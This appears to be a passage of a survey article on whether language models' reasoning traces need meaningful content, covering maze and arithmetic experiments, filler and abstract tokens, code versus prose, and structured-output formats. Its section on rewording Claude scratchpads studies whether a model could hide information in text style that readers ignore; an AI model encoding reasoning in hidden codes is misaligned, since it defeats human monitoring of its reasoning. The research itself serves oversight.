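| Traces from other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
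| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 |

The swapped model scored 81.7%, lower than the 87.6% of the model that wrote no trace. Most of the swapped model's correct answers were on short problems, which the network could solve without help from the text. On problems with 15 operations it was close to guessing, while the model with correct traces was nearly perfect. So the large benefit of correct traces for these models came from the relevant intermediate results and not from the extra positions.

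The scrambled traces fall in between. The researchers randomly reordered the tokens in the first sentences of each trace and left the later sentences intact. The scrambled part was unreadable but kept its names and numbers, and the model did much better than with no trace. This suggests that a model can use information in a form no person would write. The evidence is modest, though, because the later sentences were still readable and only the earliest steps were scrambled, some of which just copy a number from the question.

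Even the model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace and then the right answer. This happened in 0.5% of its correct answers at 15 operations and 31.6% at 23. Some of these errors are harmless. In the manatee problem, the number of manatees and the number of salivary glands are both 21, so a step that uses the wrong one gets the right result but still fails the check. The rising share of invalid traces is a good reason not to take a correct answer as proof of correct working, but it doesn't show that the model was computing something else.

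### Wrong examples for pretrained models

A model that has already learned from human text may treat bad examples differently. Several groups have tested this by fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples.

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained two small models on question-answering problems with short traces. Each trace named the type of question and the fact needed to answer it. Incorrect traces got both wrong but were paired with the right final answer. One question asked where a man had worked while he was also at Haigazian University. After training on incorrect traces, Llama-3.2-1B cited a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959 in its trace, then correctly answered that he had worked at the History Museum of Armenia.

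The effect of training on incorrect traces varied by dataset. On questions about overlapping dates, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.9% after training on incorrect traces, 52.9% with correct traces and 60.3% with answers alone. On real search queries, it scored 20.3% with incorrect traces, 26.3% with correct traces and 3.4% with answers alone. On simple reading puzzles, all three scores were above 94%. Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, did better on the date questions with correct traces (82.0%) than with incorrect ones (79.3%), but it scored highest with answers alone (82.9%).

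These results are weaker evidence than the maze results. When a model does as well without writing anything, we can't use the task to learn what the writing does. The incorrect traces may also have been less wrong than intended. By the study's measure, Llama-3.2-1B still cited the right fact for 73.6% of the date questions after training on the incorrect traces.

Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate different kinds of traces. Long traces from DeepSeek-R1 gave most of the models their best accuracy but got the lowest ratings, averaging about 3.3 to 3.5 out of 5, while the short correct traces scored above 4.5. Readers found the R1 text tiring and hard to follow, but the study has no evidence that its words meant something else to the model.

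The boldest claim that content hardly matters is in the title of a paper by Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations: Structure, not content, is what matters!* They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long solutions written by another model, which raised its average score on four sets of mathematics problems from 56.7% to 66.3%. Training on solutions that ended in wrong answers still gave 63.1%. Removing sentences with words such as "wait" and "but" gave 63.0%, and replacing 70% of the digits with random ones gave 62.0%. Disrupting the sequence of steps did more harm. Shuffling all the steps reduced the average to 56.1%, deleting them reduced it to 49.5%, and inserting extra ones reduced it to 44.5%.

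The digit result is less surprising than it looks, because the right digit is still the most likely one when 70% of digits are randomised. A random digit is right one time in ten, so the right digit appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit only 7%. A model that can already do arithmetic can therefore keep writing the right digit. When Li and colleagues randomised every digit, the right digit was no more likely than any other, and the average score fell to 2.7%, far below the untrained model's, because a model that has learned to write random numbers can't calculate with them. This looks like strong evidence that content matters, at least in the text the model itself writes.

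The meaning of the steps also depends on their order. "That can't be right, so try the other case" makes sense only after the step being rejected. Shuffling the steps leaves each sentence intact but breaks the connections between them.

Reinforcement learning can make up for very bad examples. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, planted realistic errors in GSM8K solutions, such as multiplying where the problem calls for division, and fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 on them. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. Models fine-tuned on correct solutions solved 43.6% of problems, and those fine-tuned on fully corrupted solutions averaged 13.8%. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, both reached about 60%. A model first trained on eight tiny examples with false sums, such as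 655 + 115 = 26, reached 69.3% after the same reinforcement learning, compared with 35.0% for a model trained without those examples.

A model can't learn to solve word problems from eight false sums, so it must have learned only a layout from the examples. Its ability came from pretraining and from trial and error during reinforcement learning. When a pretrained model still solves problems after seeing meaningless examples, we therefore can't infer that it reasons in meaningless text. It may have used only the examples' format.

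Other work supports the view that correct intermediate results matter. *EntroCoT* (2026) reports that fine-tuning produces better accuracy when the training data excludes solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that accuracy hardly changed when traces were reduced to numbers and symbols. On such problems, accuracy seems to depend mainly on the intermediate results and very little on the sentences around them.

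### Rewording Claude's reasoning

A 2025 experiment tested a much larger model for private codes, because reinforcement learning might teach a model to store information in features of the text that a reader would ignore. For example, a model could use a numbered list to record one result and a bulleted list to record another, then look back later at which kind of list it used.

The experimenters took 10,000 correct mathematical scratchpads from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from Anthropic. They had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reword them according to rules that standardised the style. They then trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, which had only been through pretraining, to produce the reworded scratchpads, and another copy to produce the originals. If the originals' usefulness depended on a code in their wording, the copy trained on the rewordings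 should have done worse.

It did almost as well on 1,500 attempts at MATH, a set of competition problems. Rewording the scratchpads in separate chunks, which made their style less consistent, gave slightly worse results. The rewording also made little difference for four weaker base models, though they scored much lower overall.

The experimenters trained one of the weaker models on scratchpads with words missing at random. Losing 5% of the words reduced accuracy slightly, and losing 20% reduced it much more. The drops were about the same for original and reworded scratchpads. The larger drop could mean that a fragile code had broken, but it could equally mean that models have trouble learning from badly damaged text. The experimenters also trained models to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, which provides thousands of forward passes but no reasoning. These models did poorly, as did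 models trained to leave the scratchpad empty, so the extra computation did not make up for the missing content.

One commenter objected that rewording might preserve a code in the style of the text. If the rewording model turned every numbered list into a bulleted one and every bulleted list into something else, a model trained on the result could still learn the distinction. The reply was that the reworded texts looked standardised and the rewording model chose its words with some randomness, so rewording should have broken at least a fifth of the links between style and content. If breaking a fifth of them caused the small gap in accuracy that the experiment found, breaking all of them would lower accuracy by at most five times as much, or about 7 points, whereas reasoning text as a whole raised accuracy by more than 50 points.

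That bound is rough, as acknowledged in the reply. The estimate that a fifth of the links were broken is a judgement from looking at the texts, and multiplying by five assumes that damage grows in proportion to the number of broken links. A code with built-in repetition could work just as well after losing a fifth of its links, then fail completely after losing more. The experiment also trained a new model on reworded text, so it shows that ordinary wording is enough to reach this accuracy, but doesn't directly show how the original model used its own words. Still, a code that contributed most of the 50 points would have been hard to miss.

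The rewording also sometimes changed the meaning. In one published example, the original scratchpad correctly gives the cosecant of 330° as −2, followed by a double-check. The reworded version has "This is wrong" at the same place. Accuracy held up despite such changes, so a scratchpad can work even when some of its remarks are false.

### Changing the text while the model reasons

Training a model on altered reasoning text shows what it can learn to use, but finding out what a model already uses requires altering the reasoning text it has written and letting it continue from there.

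In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes, reworded the beginning and had the model continue, or replaced the whole text with dots. The model's answer often changed with the text on some tasks and hardly ever on others. The text still helped after rewording, but dots did not provide that benefit. The same pattern appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet two years later. Larger models depended less on their written steps on most of the tasks, probably because they could already answer those questions directly.

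In later work from 2025, Paul Bogdan and colleagues tested which sentences in a reasoning text affect the answer. They had an open model restart its reasoning many times from just before a given sentence, and compared the answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a sentence of different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to affect the answer more than sentences that carried out a calculation. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that shuffling steps does harm. Calculations may still be useful even if replacing one has less effect, because the model can often redo a lost calculation a line later, whereas a change of plan alters everything after it.

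A model may also do badly after such an edit simply because the text no longer looks like anything it has written before. Before the Claude experiment, the same researchers tried rewording each paragraph as the model wrote it, and accuracy fell. But asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, with no rewording, lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7 points, so a drop after rewording is poor evidence of a hidden code. Stable accuracy after rewording is still fairly good evidence against one.

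### Is pretraining the difference?

The models' different starting points might explain the conflict. The maze models started from random weights, so no token had an ordinary meaning for them at first, whereas Claude had already been trained on an enormous amount of text that uses words in their usual senses.

Valmeekam and colleagues have some evidence on this point, because they also fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 loop-free mazes with traces in English sentences. Trained on paths alone, it solved 99.7% of mazes of the same type. With swapped traces it solved 98.0%, and with correct traces 100%. On the mazes with long corridors, it solved 78.2% with paths alone, 76.6% with swapped traces and 99.3% with correct ones. The researchers call these results largely consistent with their earlier ones, because the swapped model greatly outperforms the original Qwen3-8B, which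 solved about 1%. But training on paths alone is the better comparison. Relative to that, swapped traces improved the score only on mazes with scattered walls, from 0.2% to 0.7%, while correct traces added 21 points on the corridor mazes. For the models trained from scratch, swapped traces had added more than 70 points on mazes of the training type.

This fits the idea that irrelevant traces help a network trained from scratch learn basic facts about grids, which a pretrained model already knows or picks up quickly from the paths. But Qwen3-8B is also about twenty times larger than the maze models, and its traces were in English instead of a special notation, so pretraining isn't the only difference between the two experiments.

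The iGSM models are a more serious problem for the pretraining explanation. Like the maze models, they began with random weights, but they gained nothing from swapped traces, so pretraining can't explain the difference. A better guess is that the difference depends on what the problem requires. A small network can't finish 15 dependent operations in one pass, so it needs written results for the right problem. The maze models apparently used the trace without reading results from it.

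The need for relevant results isn't by itself a reason to prefer English. The iGSM traces consist of short formulaic definitions and equations, and a network that started with random weights learned to use them without prior training on ordinary language.

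## Can a model reason in symbols that have no meaning for people?

A model's intermediate results don't have to be in English, and perhaps they don't have to be in any form a person can read. Researchers have tried filler tokens, such as a row of dots, which have no content, and abstract tokens, which are new symbols that mean nothing until training gives them a use. Some current models do better with dots, mostly on short problems that combine a few facts or sums. A model trained to write abstract tokens has performed almost as well as one trained to write out its reasoning. But the abstract-token model learned from written reasoning, and it still wrote thousands of ordinary tokens on the hardest problems.

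### What a row of dots can do

Suppose a prompt puts 20 dots between a question and the model's answer. The dots are the same for every question, so they contain no information about this one. But the model computes a stack of hidden vectors at each dot, and attention lets those vectors use information from the question and earlier dots. So the model can work on the problem at 20 more positions.

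A model that writes dots before its answer doesn't gain any depth. Writing out an intermediate result can carry information from the top layer back to the bottom, but the next token after a dot is another dot whatever the network has computed. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, point out that a transformer with polynomially many filler tokens therefore stays within TC⁰, like one that answers immediately. They expected dots to help with problems that split into many small parts that can be solved in parallel.

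In their main test, 3SUM, a network must decide whether any three entries in a list add up to zero when each digit is added separately, ignoring carries. Take A = 05, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13. B, C and D work, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. A network can find this by using one dot for each of the six pairs of entries. At one dot it adds A and B to get 70, at another it adds C and D to get 35, and so on. One layer later, it checks at each dot whether a third entry brings the sum to 00. At the dot holding 35, B does. At the answer position, the network then only has to check whether any dot has a match. A list of 12 entries has 66 pairs, but the work still takes the same three stages.

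Pfau and colleagues trained models with 34 million parameters from scratch on this task. On lists of 12 entries, the model with dots got every answer right. A model that answered immediately got 66%, which is close to guessing, even though it had made five times as many passes through its training data.

Learning to use the dots was much harder than the construction suggests. In the successful runs, half of the training examples had the pair sums written out in place of the dots. When all the examples used dots, accuracy on lists of 14 entries stayed around 71%, no better than without dots. In eight of nine runs, written examples of a more human method, in which later steps depended on earlier results, didn't help the models use the dots. So the models learned to use the dots only after seeing a parallel method written in notation people can read.

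Sachin Goyal and colleagues tried giving models a special "pause" token to think with. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), models improved on a range of tests when pause tokens were used throughout pretraining, but results were mixed when the tokens were added only during fine-tuning.

### Do current models gain from filler?

In 2023, ordinary commercial models could not reason in symbols that have no meaning for people. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* and found no benefit from filler tokens. Dots did not help in Lanham's experiments either.

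That has changed for some newer models. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* describes a 2025 test in which Claude Opus 4.5 answered fairly easy competition problems without written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt included a string of counting numbers as filler before the answer. The wording of the instructions about the filler seems to have little effect on this gain. Accuracy was still 50.4% when the explanation of the filler was removed, and 51.1% when the prompt described the numbers as "distractor tokens".

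Brauer and colleagues found larger gains in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on short questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two recalled facts | 21 | 24 | 27 | 36 |
| Finding a letter in a recalled name | 61 | 70 | 69 | 75 |
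| Solving a system of equations | 31 | 61 | 18 | 36 |

DeepSeek V3 rose from 54% to about 72% on the Mozart type of question. Dots, numbers and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler there, but scrambled numbers or letters did about 10 points worse. Filler placed before the question didn't help. A third large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained 4 points on the letter task and nothing on addition.

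*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports a wider test of 13 models, with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 11 points on nested arithmetic and 10 on four-digit multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7 points on multiplication but lost 2 on arithmetic, and GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gain, 30 points on arithmetic, but this result is less reliable. The model's interface doesn't let testers put filler into its replies, so the gain may depend partly on which replies they could count.

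*Think Fast* (2026), the broadest test, also had the most negative result. It measured how long a task, in human working time, models can complete without written reasoning. Averaged over many benchmarks, filler made practically no difference at any length. The results probably disagree because the tests used different tasks. Models can use the extra positions for arithmetic with a few separate parts, but not for many other questions.

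Repeating the question did help GPT-5.4 and the Claude Opus models moderately in the same test. A repeated question is more than filler, because each token can attend only to earlier text. The repetition lets the network process the question's opening words again, this time with the whole question available. Pfau and colleagues built a task around this effect, in which the model had to count the pairs of numbers that sum to zero, but the key for unscrambling the numbers came last. The best model reached 94% when the scrambled numbers appeared again after the key, compared with 79% when it had to answer immediately.

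### Are the dots really doing the computing?

Higher accuracy with filler doesn't prove that the model computes anything in the filler. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that almost any kind of filler token improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions, by up to 12.4 points, with gains mostly in smaller models. More than 64 padding tokens, which normally only fill empty space in a batch of texts, made most of the models much worse. Filler could cause effects like these by changing how a model tends to answer.

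Baherwani and colleagues found that using lists of animals or colours as filler cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score to nearly zero, as the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote at length. In one set-up, filler improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication score even when they stopped the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question. The model therefore can't have gained by working on the question in those positions.

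Brauer and colleagues therefore used a technique called the logit lens, which converts the vectors at every layer into probabilities for the next token, to see which numbers were most likely at each point. A question might ask for the atomic number of tungsten, 74, plus that of carbon, 6. On such questions, the first number tended to appear in the early dots and the second in later dots. Their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers usually appeared but their sum did not.

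They also moved the stored vectors at the dots from one problem into another. Both problems required adding the same number, but to different facts, such as two people's ages at death. After the transplant, the first problem's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking for the second. The model gave that answer in 13% of cases. With systems of equations, the transplant changed the model's answer in about a third of cases, but the model gave the first problem's answer in only 6% of cases. The dots therefore carried information about the problem, but the models didn't rely on them alone.

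The equations also help show whether filler makes the computation wider or deeper. Solving one involves finding x, multiplying it, using the result to find y, multiplying again and computing the answer. When DeepSeek V3 had dots as filler, the values from these steps appeared at successive layers in the same order as when it answered immediately, but across more positions. When it wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This fits the theory that filler adds width, not depth. The chain of calculations was short enough for the network's layers, and the extra positions made a correct answer more likely.

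Baherwani and colleagues tried to strengthen the effect in Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, but neither produced an advantage from filler that lasted at test time. They also note that the gains from filler are small compared with those from written reasoning on the same problems.

### Teaching a model 64 new symbols

Abstract tokens can in principle do more than dots. The model chooses which one to write, so its choice can carry a result from the network's last layers back to its first. One token from a set of 64 carries at most 6 bits, so 128 of them carry at most 768 bits, about the maximum for 46 tokens from an ordinary vocabulary of 100,000.

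Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, trained models to use such a set. Their method, Abstract-CoT, adds 64 symbols to a model that has already learned to follow instructions. At first the network represents each symbol with a random vector. To solve a problem, the model writes up to 128 of these symbols and then an answer in ordinary text. While it writes the symbols, the program restricts it to the new set.

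Training starts with problems that come with written reasoning and an answer. For each one, the researchers put a string of abstract tokens between the reasoning and the answer. They then restrict attention. The abstract tokens can draw on the question and the written reasoning, but the answer can draw only on the question and the abstract tokens. Anything the answer takes from the written reasoning therefore has to pass through the abstract positions. Ramji and colleagues express this as

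I(C; Y | X, Z) ≤ I(C; H | X, Z).

Here I is the amount of information that two things share, C is the written reasoning, Y the answer, X the question, Z the abstract tokens and H the hidden vectors at their positions. The inequality means that the answer can't contain more information about the reasoning than those vectors do.

The vectors carry the information, and the choice of symbols doesn't necessarily carry any. The symbols are random in the first round, so they contain no information about the problem. The model can still learn to store useful information in the vectors at their positions, as it can with dots.

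The next stage is self-distillation, in which a model learns from text it has produced. The researchers remove the written reasoning, and the model generates abstract tokens from the question alone. They then train it to predict those tokens and the correct answer. They run both stages three times, and from the second round on the model also chooses the symbols in the first stage.

Reinforcement learning comes last. Another model scores each attempt from 0 to 10, and the training adjusts both the symbols and the answers.

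The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on the MATH-500 competition problems and on HotpotQA. The HotpotQA score measures how much the wording of an answer overlaps with that of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Token counts are averages per question and include the answer.

| Training | MATH-500, % correct | Tokens | HotpotQA score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 1,205 | 51.1 | 527 |
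| Answers without reasoning | 85.8 | 394 | 51.3 | 331 |
| Written reasoning | 89.8 | 1,522 | 54.8 | 679 |
| Written reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 92.6 | 1,671 | 58.1 | 735 |
| Written steps gradually removed | 88.6 | 169 | 52.7 | 136 |
| Pause tokens | 78.6 | 142 | 49.0 | 173 |
| Abstract tokens, reinforcement learning only | 82.0 | 118 | 49.0 | 149 |
| Abstract tokens, first two stages only | 88.0 | 173 | 53.7 | 174 |
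| Abstract tokens, all stages | 90.8 | 144 | 58.8 | 171 |

After all stages of training, the abstract model scored 1.8 points (nine problems) below trained written reasoning on MATH-500, while writing less than a tenth as many tokens. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, scored 94.6% with abstract tokens and 95.0% with written reasoning.

### How much of the work do the symbols do?

The abstract model's answers can include visible working. In one published example, the problem is to sum n²/2ⁿ from n = 1 upwards. After its abstract tokens, the model states a general formula for such sums, puts in one half and gets 6. In another, the problem is to count the five-digit multiples of 5 whose digits add up to 20, and the model gives the correct answer, 1,116, with no visible working. The written version splits that problem into two cases and finds 597 and 519. Unless the model had seen the problem before,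 it probably did useful computation at the abstract tokens, but these are only a few selected examples.

On AIME 2025, a much harder competition, the abstract model clearly relied mostly on ordinary text. It wrote an average of 3,438 tokens per problem, of which at most 128 could be abstract, so at least 96% were ordinary text in the answer. It scored 24.4%, compared with 25.6% for trained written reasoning and 23.3% for the untrained model. The competition has only 30 problems, and the scores look like averages over three attempts at each, in which case each score differs from the next by one correct attempt. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the abstract model scored 50.5% with only 174 tokens, compared with 51.5% for written reasoning and 44.9% without training. This result is better evidence for the symbols, because the answer had little room for reasoning.

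The model trained by gradually removing written steps raises another doubt, because it scored 88.6% on MATH-500 without abstract tokens, slightly more than the abstract model before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then added 2.8 points to both the abstract model and the written one. The same gain would have brought the model with its steps removed to 91.4%. We can't tell from these results whether it would have gained that much, but little of the abstract model's performance on MATH-500 can be explained only by its symbols. The evidence for the symbols is somewhat stronger on HotpotQA, where the abstract model was a point ahead before reinforcement learning.

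Ramji and colleagues also compared reasoning in symbols with a fairly weak form of written reasoning. They switched off Qwen3's "thinking mode", which produces long reasoning, to keep the comparison controlled. We therefore can't tell from their results whether 128 symbols could replace the long reasoning that these models normally use on hard problems.

Ramji and colleagues tested whether the symbols form something like a language by shuffling them before the model answered. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, about the level of the untrained model. Shuffling the lines of written reasoning reduced accuracy from 92.6% to 81.6%. They take this as evidence that the model combines its symbols in a meaningful order. But order can also matter for symbols that carry no message. In the experiments of Brauer and colleagues, scrambled counting numbers helped less than ordered ones, though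 neither sequence was related to the question. A model trained on certain patterns of symbols may simply do worse with unfamiliar ones.

Ramji and colleagues tried vocabularies from one symbol to 512. With a single symbol, the model can only choose how many times to write it, so the string works almost like a row of trained dots. On all three main tests, scores rose with the number of symbols and then levelled off or fell slightly, and they settled on 64 as the best size. On HotpotQA, the rise from one to 64 was nearly linear. Extra positions alone wouldn't explain these gains, which suggests that variety among the symbols helps.

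Using a variety of symbols could still help even if the symbols don't carry results from one step to the next. Each new symbol has its own learned vector, so different symbols could cause the network to perform different computations at different positions, even if the model wrote much the same string for every problem. Researchers could test this directly by giving the model the abstract tokens from another problem. If it performed just as well, the choice of symbols would not carry information specific to the problem.

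Ramji and colleagues also found that the model used a few symbols very often and most rarely, with frequencies close to a power law. Word frequencies in human languages follow a similar pattern, and the researchers see this as a sign that the model learned reusable concepts. This is weak evidence, since typing letters and spaces at random also produces "words" with roughly these frequencies. The model trained only with reinforcement learning also came to favour some symbols heavily, though in a less regular pattern, and it did no better than the untrained model.

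In a commentary on their work, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo ask whether models need the representations of words they inherit from pretraining to reason well. They conclude that models can learn to use symbols without these representations, but acknowledge that they cannot yet translate a string of symbols into concepts people understand. Their conclusion seems right for the symbols themselves, but the network that reads them had already learned from human text, and it learned how to use the symbols from written solutions. When the same model was trained with reinforcement learning alone, without those solutions, it scored 82.0% on MATH-500, slightly below the 82.4% it scored with no additional training.

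## Do code and formal notation serve better than prose?

Language models learn code, algebra and logical notation during pretraining, but not abstract tokens. These notations are more precise than prose, and people can still read them. How well they work depends on what happens after the model writes them.

In some systems, the model writes a program, an ordinary interpreter runs it, and the program's output becomes the answer. Program of Thoughts and program-aided language models, two methods from 2022, work this way. In other systems, the model writes equations, pseudocode, logical formulas or a table, and nothing runs them. The model reads them back as it would prose. Only the second kind of system allows a comparison between notation and prose as media for the model's own computation, because in the first kind the interpreter does part of the work.

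Much of the praise for code concerns systems with an interpreter to run it. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025), for example, presents CodeAdapt, in which the model writes code, sees its output, and uses prose to interpret that output and guide the next step. Good results from CodeAdapt are evidence for the combination of prose, code and interpreter, but they don't show how much the code would help without the interpreter.

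### One problem in three notations

A baker has 96 rolls. She packs them in boxes of ten and sells each full box for $7, then sells the leftover rolls for 50 cents each. How much money does she take in?

In prose, a model might write that 96 rolls fill 9 boxes and leave 6 over, that the boxes bring in $63 and the loose rolls $3, and that she takes $66. In equations, the same work is

96 = 9 × 10 + 6
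9 × 7 = 63
6 × 0.5 = 3
63 + 3 = 66

And in Python it might be

```
boxes = 96 // 10
loose = 96 % 10
total = boxes * 7 + loose * 0.5
```

where // divides and drops the remainder, and % gives the remainder.

The prose gives every result and what it refers to, but not the general method, so a reader who wanted the answer for 137 rolls would have to work out which steps to repeat. The equations also give every result, but they don't label 63 as dollars or 6 as rolls, so the model has to recover that from the question. The code gives a method that works for any number of rolls, and its variable names, which are English words, identify each quantity, but it doesn't contain the numbers 9, 6 and 66.

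A program describes how to compute the state but doesn't contain it. A model that has written these three lines still has to compute the values, either in its hidden vectors or by writing more text. If it adds "boxes = 9, loose = 6, total = 66", it is writing the kind of scratchpad that Nye and colleagues used in 2021. The formal alternative to prose as a medium is therefore a record of values, which most experiments with code don't test.

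### The same code with and without an interpreter

*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the notation from the effect of the interpreter. The researchers gave six models 1,113 problems from 40 tasks, such as arithmetic, sorting and finding routes through a graph. In one condition, the prompt forbade code and the model reasoned in prose. In another, the model wrote a Python function, worked through it step by step and gave an answer. In the last, the researchers ran the same function in Python. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

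| Problems | Prose | Code, worked through by the model | Code, run in Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 tasks | 17.2 | 17.4 | 48.8 |
| Basic arithmetic | 46.2 | 47.3 | 86.2 |
| Hard optimisation and routing | 17.6 | 16.8 | 69.7 |
| Sorting, scheduling and convex hulls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Writing code instead of prose made almost no difference to accuracy unless Python ran the code. The overall gap between prose and simulated code was 0.15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to +0.61. Running the programs in Python gave the right answer in 48.8% of cases, and in about two thirds of those the model's simulation ended in a wrong answer. The model was right and Python wrong in only 1.6% of all cases. In the remaining cases, about half of the total, both failed, so poor execution by the models explains Python's advantage but only some of their wrong answers.

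Models that specialise in code did not consistently score higher with it either. In a separate run on a quarter of the data, Grok Code Fast scored 47.7% both in prose and when simulating code, while Qwen3-Coder scored 30.2% and 26.9% respectively.

This is the best controlled comparison available, but the models simulated their code in prose, so it compared prose with a program followed by prose. It shows that writing a program first doesn't help, but it doesn't show that a formal record of values would do as well as sentences. The very low scores also leave little room for a difference to appear. The zeros for sorting are odd, since current models can easily write a sorting program, and the cause may be how the tasks required the answers to be written.

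Newer models gain less from a code interpreter. On 350 of the problems, GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% in prose, 41.4% with simulated code and 54.0% with Python. Claude Opus 4.6's results don't show whether prose or simulated code works better, because too many answers are missing. It scored 52.7% on 330 answers in prose and 73.4% on 158 answers with simulated code, but if every missing answer counted as wrong, prose would lead by 50% to 33%. The true difference could lie almost anywhere between those two results.

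Tong and colleagues also prove that code can do no worse than prose, under certain assumptions. They represent a piece of reasoning as a core that determines the answer plus incidental wording that doesn't. If a simple linear predictor gives the wording weights v, its expected squared error is

error from the core + vᵀΣv

where Σ measures how much the wording varies. With a single number for the wording, the second term is v² times the variance. If the variance is 1 for code and 1.5 for prose, a predictor with v = 0.2 has an additional error of 0.04 with code and 0.06 with prose. The proof assumes that prose varies in more ways than code and that this variation carries no information about the answer. Anyone who thinks prose is the better medium would reject exactly that assumption, so the theorem doesn't advance the argument much.

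Their last experiment points slightly the other way. They had each model translate its programs into prose, then gave the same model the question and the translation. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 39.0% of questions correctly from the question alone, 52.0% with a translated program and 56.5% with its original prose. Across models, the difference between the two kinds of prose was not statistically significant, but Haiku scored 4.5 to 13.3 points lower with the translation in all seven settings. This may be because ordinary reasoning includes intermediate results, whereas a translated program may still describe only a method.

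Equations can record results, but the models that Wei and colleagues prompted, and did not train, to write them gained little on GSM8K. Later models that trained on short equations used them well, so prose seems dispensable for arithmetic once a model has practiced with equations. Prose may still help at the start of a problem, when the model has to work out from the story which calculation to do.

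### When the answer has to fit a form

A larger body of work tests required output formats. The most common is JSON, which labels each piece of data, as in {"answer": 66}. Companies often require JSON because software can read it reliably. Researchers have debated since 2024 whether requiring it makes models reason worse.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) concluded that strict output formats hindered reasoning, though they helped on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick a label. Will Kurt of .txt, a company that sells software for structured output, disputed this in *Say What You Mean*. According to *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, an independent review of the dispute, Kurt's reply showed that for one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the losses came mostly from poor prompts, unfair comparisons and the misuse of a second AI model to extract answers from free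 text. It also found the original study seriously flawed but judged the reply not fully satisfactory.

Prompt design can easily produce such a result. If a form puts the "answer" field above the "reasoning" field, the model has to answer before writing any steps, and the loss comes from the order of the fields, not from JSON.

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) controlled for the prompt. The JSON prompt was 1,774 characters long and asked for the known values, an approach, worked steps with checks, and a final answer. A detailed prose prompt asked for the same things in free text, and a short one only asked the model to think step by step. The table shows accuracy on 100 of the hardest problems in the MATH collection, averaged over three runs.

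| Model | Short prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

JSON did not lower Sonnet's score, but it greatly lowered Haiku's and GPT-4o-mini's, even compared with the detailed prose prompt. Haiku's score fell largely because the JSON form used up its token limit before it reached an answer. GPT-4o-mini scored 28 points lower with JSON than with the short prompt, even with four times the token limit and no answers cut off. On the easier GSM8K problems, JSON changed no model's score by more than four points.

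Fan explains this by saying that a model working near its limit has no spare capacity to keep track of a format. That fits the contrast between easy and hard problems. It fits Haiku less well, since Haiku and Sonnet scored almost the same in prose and so seemed to have about equal spare capacity. "Capacity" here is partly a label for whatever makes one model handle JSON better than another.

Reasoning first and filling in the form afterwards recovered most of the loss. In a separate set of runs, GPT-4o-mini scored 59.6% in prose, 37.4% when it reasoned inside the form, and 56.7% when it reasoned freely and then copied its solution into JSON. When the interface forced GPT-4o-mini to reply only by filling in the inputs of a function, it wrote less than half as much text and got 10% right.

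Other groups also favor separating reasoning from formatting. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models on four formats and found that just asking for a format caused most of the performance loss, before any software restricted which tokens the model could write. Separating the two steps recovered most of that loss. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, propose a system that lets the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, then enforces the format.

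Researchers agree less about how common the problem is. Lee and colleagues saw little or no loss in most recent closed models. Fan reports that Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on AIME competition problems, but the difference is only seven problems out of 133. Fan also cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues, who found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

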